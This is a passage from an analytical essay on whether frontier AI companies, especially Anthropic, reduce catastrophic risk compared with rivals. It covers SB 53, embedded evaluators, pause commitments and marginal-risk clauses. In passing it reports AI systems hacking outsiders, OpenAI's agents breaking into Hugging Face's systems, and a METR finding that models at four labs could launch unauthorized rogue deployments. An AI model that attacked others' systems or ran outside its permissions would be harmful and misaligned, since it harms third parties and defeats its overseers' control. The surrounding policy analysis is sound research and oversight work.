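SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" in the law when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement in full.

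Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 days before the legislature's final vote. Lawmakers had already shown that they could pass such bills without its endorsement. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 with only lukewarm support from Anthropic, and New York's legislature passed a bill similar to SB 53 in June 2025 without Anthropic's endorsement. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was harder to convince than the lawmakers.

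SB 53 was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and by the time he signed it, a group of experts he had appointed had recommended transparency rules and a frontier company, Anthropic, was backing the bill. One veto and one signature are too little evidence to separate the effects of these changes. Anthropic's support may have mattered a great deal if Newsom wanted proof that the industry could accept the law, and correspondence with his office might show whether he did. Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor the bill, also has a claim to credit.

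Even if California passed its law entirely because of Anthropic, t would not be zero, because the European Union had already begun to require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

The law's effect on conduct is uncertain, including at Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than its own scaling policy and has nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Amodei says the company needs the second document for flexibility. That concern is reasonable, since the company could face penalties for breaking its published framework, but it means that a law can make a voluntary practice mandatory in a weaker form.

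### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman responded on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would do the same. Of the three cases, this one best supports Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI responded publicly and almost at once.

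The idea was older than the pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that researchers and METR had argued for years that testing a finished model shortly before its release comes too late. One reason is that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and interviews with key employees for a review of its risk report. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, looking for ways its models could escape control, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR therefore deserves some of the credit for the practice, as does Anthropic for giving it access.

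Pressure also came from other sources. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI research. The attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents followed, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for proposing a slower pace. An accident that frightens the whole industry can lead several companies to adopt the same precaution independently.

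The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September and agreed to work with "independent auditors". The signatories included Meta and xAI as well as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This promise came less than three weeks after Altman's and was weaker than Amodei's, because an auditor does not necessarily work inside a company with an employee's access. Anthropic brought the use of auditors forward by very little if the White House would have asked for them anyway, but Amodei had much more influence if officials took the idea from his essay. Drafts of the accord from before 12 September would help to show where the idea came from.

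In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI credited the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Companies have reason not to credit competitors, so the omission is only weak evidence against Anthropic's influence.

What OpenAI did was narrower than what Altman had promised:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
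|---|---|---|
| First evaluators at work | Six people from METR | Six from Apollo Research, and teams from three other groups |
| Access | Described as employee-like | Limited to agreed questions and materials |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

The terms come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

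In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might not be able to tell whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for agreeing to terms that let Apollo say so publicly.

The promise spread within days, and a weaker version of the practice followed two months later. Some critics also doubt the original version. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The best evidence of changed conduct would be a model that either company delayed or retrained because of an embedded evaluator's findings.

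### Nine costly choices

Calvin had asked in October 2026 what kind of company Anthropic had become. Amodei replied with nine things it had done in the past year that he said were commercially costly and good for safety. An offset certifier would apply investment analysis to each one and ask whether the company would have done it for the money alone. Some of the choices could have brought commercial benefits as well:

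| Choice | Cost to Anthropic | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | Rivals must publish what Anthropic already did |
| Strict safeguards on biology | Annoyed users | Less risk of scandal and lawsuits |
| Holding back Mythos-class models until June | Part of a lead of several months | Less risk that criminals would use them |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political hostility | Influence over new laws |
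| Its dispute with the Pentagon | Government business | Appeal to staff and some customers |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Bad relations with chipmakers | Fewer chips for Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Revenue | Harder for Chinese rivals to copy its models |
| Publishing detailed reports on its models | Staff time and embarrassing findings | Trust |
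| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Reputation |

A possible benefit does not mean that it outweighed the harm from the choice. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A few grateful recruits would not obviously make up for that. Mowshowitz accepts that all nine choices had serious drawbacks. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

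The delay to Mythos is the easiest to test. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a small group working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

Anthropic's financial forecasts from February would show how much it sacrificed by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company expected to earn $4 billion from an immediate release and saw a 10% chance of a serious attack that would cost it $10 billion. The expected loss from an attack would be $1 billion, so waiting would make no sense commercially and concern for safety would be the natural explanation. With a 50% chance of an attack, the expected loss would be $5 billion, and a company that cared only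 about profit would have waited too.

Even a choice that passes this test is evidence of Anthropic's motives, not of its effect on others. The delay may have helped directly by giving defenders time to fix their software, but that benefit belongs under c, the risk from Anthropic's own systems. The delay would count towards b only if it made a rival hold back a dangerous model that it would otherwise have released. The defenders' head start was also limited, because by October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

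Rivals did not follow Anthropic on several of the other choices. Axios describes Anthropic as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, the opposite of what a race to the top predicts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks attacked the kind of regulator that Amodei wants as "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers). Seeing such attacks may discourage rivals from speaking up.

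### Can safety be both a sacrifice and a selling point?

Amodei says that safety loses Anthropic business but also attracts staff and customers. Both can be true, since a company might lose sales this year and gain better researchers for the next five. But a rival will copy Anthropic's safety practices only if the gains in staff and customers outweigh the lost business.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $100 million a year, and that a company without it loses recruits and customers worth $120 million to a competitor that has it. The company will adopt the safeguard. Once both have it, neither gains an advantage, but each keeps it because dropping it would cost more than it saved. If the safeguard costs $150 million, the company will go without it and accept the loss of recruits and customers.

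A race to the top should therefore spread easy practices more readily than burdensome ones. The three cases roughly fit this prediction. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and many companies did it. OpenAI immediately matched the promise of evaluators but was slower and less generous in giving them access. However, three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they leave out safeguards that companies may have copied quietly.

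The model also limits how much credit the leader can take. If a safeguard obviously pays for itself, rivals would probably have found it anyway, so t is high. If it never does, they won't copy it, so b is close to zero. Anthropic's claim is strongest for practices that rivals thought too expensive until Anthropic showed otherwise. Amodei describes the strategy in much the same way, writing that Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

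Anthropic has succeeded commercially. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points to its two consecutive profitable quarters and describes it as winning the AI race. This success makes Anthropic a more persuasive example to rivals, who can see that caution did not ruin it. It also suggests that the company could bear the combined cost of the nine choices, however much any one of them hurt.

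### What the critics say

Calvin's own list has nine items. The first four concern speed: Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, uses Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on accelerating its research. The next two concern its safety policies, including the compliance framework. The last three concern its dealings with government. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake. Someone from the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

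Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the frontier. He said the policy changes were necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them, but argued that the company's costly choices "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

Nobody can weigh the two lists against each other in this way. Amodei's list measures what Anthropic gave up, while much of Calvin's is about speed and so is relevant to *a*, the risk from speeding up the race.

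The draft bill matters most for Anthropic's claim to have improved the law. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that any federal override of state law should be narrow, that the draft took its risk threshold from existing California law, and that Anthropic would revise the language. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because the draft also made it hard for the government to block a dangerous model quickly. If Anthropic takes credit for SB 53, it also has to take responsibility for any later effort of its own that would have weakened state law.

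On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organizer, the Center for AI Safety, charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

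Amodei had already addressed the last two charges in his reply to Calvin. On the first charge, his essay at the end of November proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposal is serious, but the limits would also restrain Anthropic's rivals, so it does not contradict the charge that Anthropic is racing in the absence of such a law.

The Statement does not set out a baseline. Its signatories would struggle to agree on one, because some want to stop building frontier AI and others want to build it as fast as possible. The evidence they cite is about whether Anthropic is honest and keeps its promises, not whether the world would be safer without it.

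*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists among the arguments for it that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, argues that a company that decides to build superintelligence because it can't stop the race has a greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances. By that standard, having rivals copy its safety practices is not enough if the companies are all still racing.

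### Claims by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a better documented case of influence than any of Anthropic's three. In 2017 it published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, and presented it as a step towards safe AI. The method became a standard part of training chatbots across the industry.

However, OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together, so OpenAI cannot claim all the credit. One of the co-authors was Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The method also made language models much more useful, which gave every company a commercial reason to adopt it or invent something similar, so t is probably high. It also helped make ChatGPT possible. If ChatGPT sped up the race as much as Google's reaction suggests, the method increased a as well as b, and it could have raised or lowered total risk.

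Google DeepMind presents its Frontier Safety Framework as a way to find dangerous abilities before they cause harm. DeepMind published it after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, and just before the Seoul summit, so it has little claim to have started the practice. But DeepMind researchers led a 2023 paper on testing for dangerous abilities, which came out four months before Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic gets credit for the framework OpenAI published three months later, DeepMind should get some credit for Anthropic's policy.

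Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all took part in METR's 2026 study, which allows a rare comparison of their conduct. METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which models run without permission to pursue their own goals. The companies may still differ in how easily this could happen or how soon someone would notice. But the company that claims to lead on safety had not eliminated the risk either.

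## Can every company's claim be true at once?

Several companies can each be right that they make the world safer, even if together they make it much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies build frontier AI and each is more careful than the company that would take its place:

| Who builds frontier AI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three companies | 10% |
| Two of them and a more careless replacement | 11% |
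| Nobody | 1% |

Each of the three companies can truthfully say that it lowers the risk by one percentage point, even though together they raise it by nine points, from 1% to 10%.

Adding up the three claims is misleading because each company measures its effect against a world in which the other two keep building. The sum, a reduction of three points, implies that the risk would be 13% without the companies, but none of them has measured what would happen if all three stopped.

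The nine points also depend on a baseline. If the three companies closed and three careless ones replaced them, the risk might be 13%, and the companies would be right about their combined effect. A critic who blames them for the nine points therefore has to explain what would keep the replacements out, such as a law or a treaty.

Sometimes the claims can't all be true. In the example, the replacement comes from outside the group. Suppose instead that the two remaining companies would split a departing company's chips and customers equally. If we ignore a company's influence on the others, it then lowers the risk only if it is safer than the average of the other two. At most two of the three can meet that condition, so at least one claim is false.

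The three AI companies are closer to the CDM's coal plants than to double counting in carbon markets. Each plant could emit less than the one someone else would have built, while all of them together still added to emissions. Double counting means claiming the same reduction twice. For example, a government might sell credits for protecting a forest and also count the same tonnes towards its own climate target. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that authorizes another country to use the credits has to add those tonnes back to its own emissions accounts. This works because both claims are about one reduction. Better accounting would not help with the AI companies, because each claims a separate improvement.

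The companies' baselines also depend on one another. Company A builds because B and C are building, and they build partly because A is. Individual and joint choices differ in the same way in the economic model of competing labs, where takeoff lasts 18 months if three labs choose separately and 69 months under a common rule.

### Is it wrong to take part if someone else would?

On one view, only the difference a person makes matters, so a company that lowers the risk from 11% to 10% should keep building, whatever the three companies do together. On another view, taking part in something harmful can be wrong even if someone else would have done the same thing in your place.

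The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. George should accept if the choice is judged by the difference he makes. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's own convictions as just one more item to weigh.

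In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one person's bowl. In the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody would notice what he took. Glover argued that each bandit is still responsible for his fraction of the harm to each villager, and that these fractions add up to one whole lunch.

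That is a reply to people who say their contribution is too small to matter, but not to a bandit who says another would have taken the same beans. Glover treated the bandit's claim as a separate argument, in which side effects, such as the example one person's refusal sets for others, matter a great deal.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains support for both views. In one case, 100 miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people alone elsewhere while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Parfit concluded that you should go elsewhere, because that saves 110 people in total instead of 100, even though your quarter share of the miners would be 25 lives. By the same reasoning, giving each AI company a third of the nine points would be a poor guide to what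 any one of them should do.

In another case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit thought both acted wrongly because together they killed him. He held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

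The three AI companies form such a group if nobody would replace them. If careless companies would replace them, the three could not prevent the harm by themselves, and the group would have to include companies that have not built anything yet. Whether others would replace the three therefore matters on Parfit's view too.

Parfit also considered someone who acts only because others have already caused the danger. In his example, a poisoner gives a man a drug that will soon kill him painfully. A second person, knowing this, kills the man painlessly before the poison does, because that is the only way to save someone else's life. Parfit blamed only the poisoner, because the second person would not have killed the man if he had not been poisoned.

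An AI company could use this defence if it would stop building once the others did. Amodei's position is harder to reconcile with that condition. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and only one of his reasons, keeping authoritarian states from building AI first, is about rivals. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks people can build it safely, would still apply if every rival stopped.

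Courts have faced a version of the two-gunmen case. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research group GovAI, gives the example of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. This is a reason to reject "it made no difference" as a complete defence, but an AI company that lowers the risk has a better argument than an operator whose conduct made no difference.

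Defenders of building AI sometimes compare it to a surgeon's dangerous operation on a dying patient. The comparison works if the surgeon didn't cause the patient's disease, but it is weaker for AI companies because much of the danger they are responding to comes from one another.

### What if similar people decide alike?

A company might have more influence than it thinks if others in its position reason the same way. Imagine two copies of a computer program playing the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. The copies always make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 2 each, and the program does better by not racing. Functional decision theory generalizes this into a rule of choosing as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do.

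Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, has said in online comments that his investment did little to help create Anthropic, because its founders could easily have raised the money from venture capitalists. But he accepts that it is fair to criticize his choice as a policy for people like him, not only as a single act. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the profits on safety, which he notes is similar to that of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in Anthropic.

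If Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, Anthropic would have existed even if every investor worried about AI had refused to fund it. Their refusal might have changed who owned the company and what the owners did with the profits. It might also have made recruiting harder, though Tallinn is unsure how much his support helped with that.

For an AI company, the size of the effect depends on how many others would follow. Let q be the probability that everyone else, including any replacements, stops if one of the three companies does. Otherwise, the others continue and a careless company takes its place. The expected risk if it stops is

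q × 1% + (1 − q) × 11%

If the company stops, the expected risk is below 10% whenever q, the chance that others follow, is above 10%. On these numbers, a fairly small chance that others would follow is enough to justify stopping, because everyone stopping reduces the risk much more than the company building in place of a replacement does. If a replacement would raise the risk to 20% instead of 11%, q would have to be above about 53%.

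The usual reply is that most rivals don't reason this way. Wei Dai, who has worked on this family of decision theories, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, but he does not rely on this argument. He guesses that human decisions are hardly linked in this sense and that ordinary game theory works well enough. He declined to invest mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk.

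Someone who stops building AI because of this argument can expect the same choice only from others whom it would persuade. That excludes a chief executive who wants profits or thinks AI is safe. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did reason alike, as both groups concluded that a more careful developer should build advanced AI first. But Google was building AI before either company existed, and it would not have stopped if both groups had refused. The argument is therefore more persuasive for investors and researchers who worry about AI than for the whole industry.

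Rivals might also follow for reasons that don't depend on an unusual theory of decisions. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product was too dangerous, politicians and employees elsewhere might take the danger more seriously. That would raise q, but nobody knows by how much.

### Which safeguards may a company relax?

Some companies' safety policies include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard when competitors already pose a similar risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models.

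OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

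According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But when OpenAI classified its Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 update.

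The clause in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is mostly about security against theft. Williams and colleagues quote it as allowing lower security if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Google DeepMind also writes that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise in these passages to stay more protective than the developer it compares itself with.

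A company has a good case for relaxing its security if anyone can already download an equally capable model, because guarding its own from thieves then adds little protection. The case is less convincing when a rival's model is private and the rival could still improve its security.

Anthropic no longer has such a clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead sets out what the company must do if it defends a decision by pointing to other developers' risks. When risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to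 admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the company adds little to the total.

Anthropic's procedures are stricter than those the other two companies describe, but they don't set a minimum level of protection. OpenAI promises to stay safer than the rival it names, whereas Anthropic could publish the required analysis, get the approvals and go ahead without having to be safer than any rival. Its other commitments on particular safeguards would still apply.

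Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that accounts for "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable from Anthropic's point of view because it doesn't control its rivals, but OpenAI could say the same about the risks from Anthropic's systems. If every company reasons this way, every risk in the industry is counted as unavoidable by some company, including risks that the companies could avoid by agreement.

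### How comparisons could lower standards

A company can lower its safety standards even while trying to stay safer than its rivals. In an invented example, two companies' safeguards both score 80 out of 100. Each company underestimates the other's score by 10 points and aims to stay five points above its estimate. The first company thinks its rival is at 70, so it drops to 75. The rival then thinks the first company is at 65 and drops to 70. After one more move each, they are at 65 and 60, and each has believed throughout that it was the safer company.

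Such mistakes are likely because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't see everything a developer did before release. Companies may also be biased towards their own safety measures. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously would help only if OpenAI had access to its rival's evidence.

Relaxing a safeguard can also add risk when the estimate is correct. If one model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon is already available, a second adds no risk only if the terrorists know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all of these conditions would hold. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, more users mean more harm. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

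Small increases might also go unnoticed. Each company could reasonably judge its own change minor, while no one was responsible for checking the total. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had more deaths.

No published case shows one company relaxing a safeguard and others relaxing theirs in response. The clauses make this possible, but they also require companies to give their reasons publicly, which might discourage companies from using them. A company without such a clause could lower its standards quietly.

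### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

This promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

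On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic says that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused could also lose its ability to do safety research.

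An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. As in the three-company example, each of these two companies gives the others' conduct as a reason for its own.

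Anthropic's explanation is a serious argument, and the company admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. By the standard for offset projects, it should publish the evidence for that forecast and show how likely a lone pause was to make the world less safe. A company with a lead, for example, might lose little influence during a short pause but could fall far behind during a long one.

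Critics also object that people had relied on the promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

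His question matters for the race to the top. If Anthropic gets credit when rivals copy its safety framework, it must also accept some responsibility if they copy its decision to weaken that framework. So far, that influence has been plausibly predicted but not documented.

Anthropic still slowed down on its own after dropping the promise. In November 2026, it delayed its next pretraining run and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But rivals can't rely on restraint that Anthropic can end at any time. A binding promise would give them more reason to slow down too.

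### Can "we will stop if others do" solve the problem?

A conditional promise lets a company support a joint pause without risking being the only one to stop. Anthropic makes three such promises. The first two apply to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
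| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing also would not apply if the leading project were careless.

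Suppose that all three companies in the example promised to be careful once they had strong evidence that the other two were. If all three were already careful, the promises would help keep them that way. If none were, no company would have to become careful first, so all three could keep their promises forever while the risk stayed at 10%. One careless company would also release the other two from their promises.

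Treaties deal with this by making everyone's obligations begin together. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. AI companies could likewise sign an agreement to pause that starts on a fixed date once every company on a list has signed. No company would have to stop first, but the list would need to include the companies likely to replace those that paused, and the signatories would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

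American competition law could discourage rivals from agreeing to develop less, because such an agreement could look like an illegal restriction of output. Felstead argues that even a small prospect of legal action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, and suggests legislation or official guidance to protect them. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures to help companies coordinate and monitor one another. Neither step commits a company to stop, but both are evidence against treating the other companies' behaviour as fixed.

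## What would a rigorous test of such a claim require?

A rigorous test would fix the claim, the comparison and the rules of evidence before anyone knew the result. Nobody appears to have run one on an AI company. The closest attempt is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has a section on how the company speeds up AI development elsewhere and another on the good it does as a frontier company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic lists four ways it speeds up others: rivals train on its models' answers, they use Claude in their own research, its discoveries spread, and its profits attract investment. Anthropic concludes that continuing to build AI passes a cost-benefit test, but Mowshowitz responds that the company would be expected to think so.

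Carbon offset developers also evaluated their own projects, and researchers have since identified mistakes in those evaluations. Each step below is meant to prevent one of those mistakes.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and its period. "Anthropic makes AI safer" is too vague to be wrong. "If Anthropic closed on 1 January 2027, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 would rise" is specific enough to test. The claim also has to cover everything the company does. UNFCCC requires a landfill operator that captures gas and sells the energy to test the two together. Chinese manufacturers reported the savings from a new boiler while emissions from the whole factory rose.

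2. Name several baselines. The company might never have existed, might close now, might have entered the field two years later, or might do safety research without training frontier models. Governments and companies might also agree to slow down together. Developers of coal plants in the CDM considered only an outdated plant as the alternative. The choice matters just as much for AI. Williams and colleagues mention a baseline in which people have only the models available in 2023. A new model could add a lot of risk by that standard and almost none compared with a rival's latest release.

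3. Have outsiders choose among them. Forest developers picked their own reference areas, which inflated their baselines. The people who choose an AI company's baselines should not own its shares, work for a rival or have campaigned to close it.

4. Record predictions in advance. Before announcing a new safeguard, Anthropic could give an outsider a sealed forecast of which rivals would copy it, by when, and when they would have adopted it anyway. This would stop the company from taking credit later for whatever its rivals happened to do. The CDM's requirement that developers show they had considered credits before starting a project worked for a similar reason.

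5. Look for comparison cases. Forest developers relied on old forecasts when they could have tracked similar forests. There is no second AI industry to track, but there are smaller events. OpenAI stopped its training runs for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Mowshowitz. Rivals' internal schedules from those weeks would show whether they slowed down, hurried or did nothing. It would be weak evidence, since two weeks is short and the attack also alarmed OpenAI's rivals.

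6. Choose assumptions that don't favour the claimant. A wind developer could pass the CDM's investment test by understating its income by a ninth. If rivals would fill somewhere between 80% and 100% of a company's place, a company that claims to reduce risk should use 80%, and a critic who claims the opposite should use 100%. UNFCCC requires more caution where the evidence is less certain.

7. Count the effects on rivals. A company that provokes its rivals into rushing must count that as a harm and leave their rushed systems out of the baseline. Otherwise it would gain from a danger it caused, as the Russian chemical plants did.

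8. Publish a range, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Certifiers gave each project a yes or no and a number of credits, which hid how weak the evidence often was.

9. Set a date and a list of events that force a new test. Forest developers could keep a baseline for ten years, even after Brazil's government had brought deforestation under control.

### An example with invented numbers

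Suppose a company's own systems add 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (c = 8). Rivals would add 10 points if they filled all of its place (r = 10), but would fill only 90% of it (s = 0.9). Its safety work lowers the risk at other companies by 3 points (b = 3), half of which would have happened anyway (t = 0.5). It adds 2 points by speeding up the race (a = 2). In the formula for net risk reduction, this gives

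0.9 × 10 − 8 + 3 × (1 − 0.5) − 2 = 0.5

The company lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Small changes in the inputs can reverse this result:

| Change | Net risk reduction (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Rivals would fill 85% of its place | 0 |
| Rivals would fill 70% of its place | −1.5 |
| It adds 1 point by speeding up the race | 1.5 |
| It adds 3 points by speeding up the race | −0.5 |
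| 20% of its safety benefit would have come anyway | 1.4 |
| 80% of its safety benefit would have come anyway | −0.4 |

Keeping the other numbers as they were, the company breaks even if a is 2.5 or if t is about 0.67.

Someone who thinks rivals could replace the models and the safety work equally well should set s and t to the same number, x. The net reduction is then 10x − 8 + 3(1 − x) − 2, or 7x − 7, which is zero when x is 1 and negative when x is less than 1. On these figures, the company reduces risk only if its safety work is harder to replace than its models.

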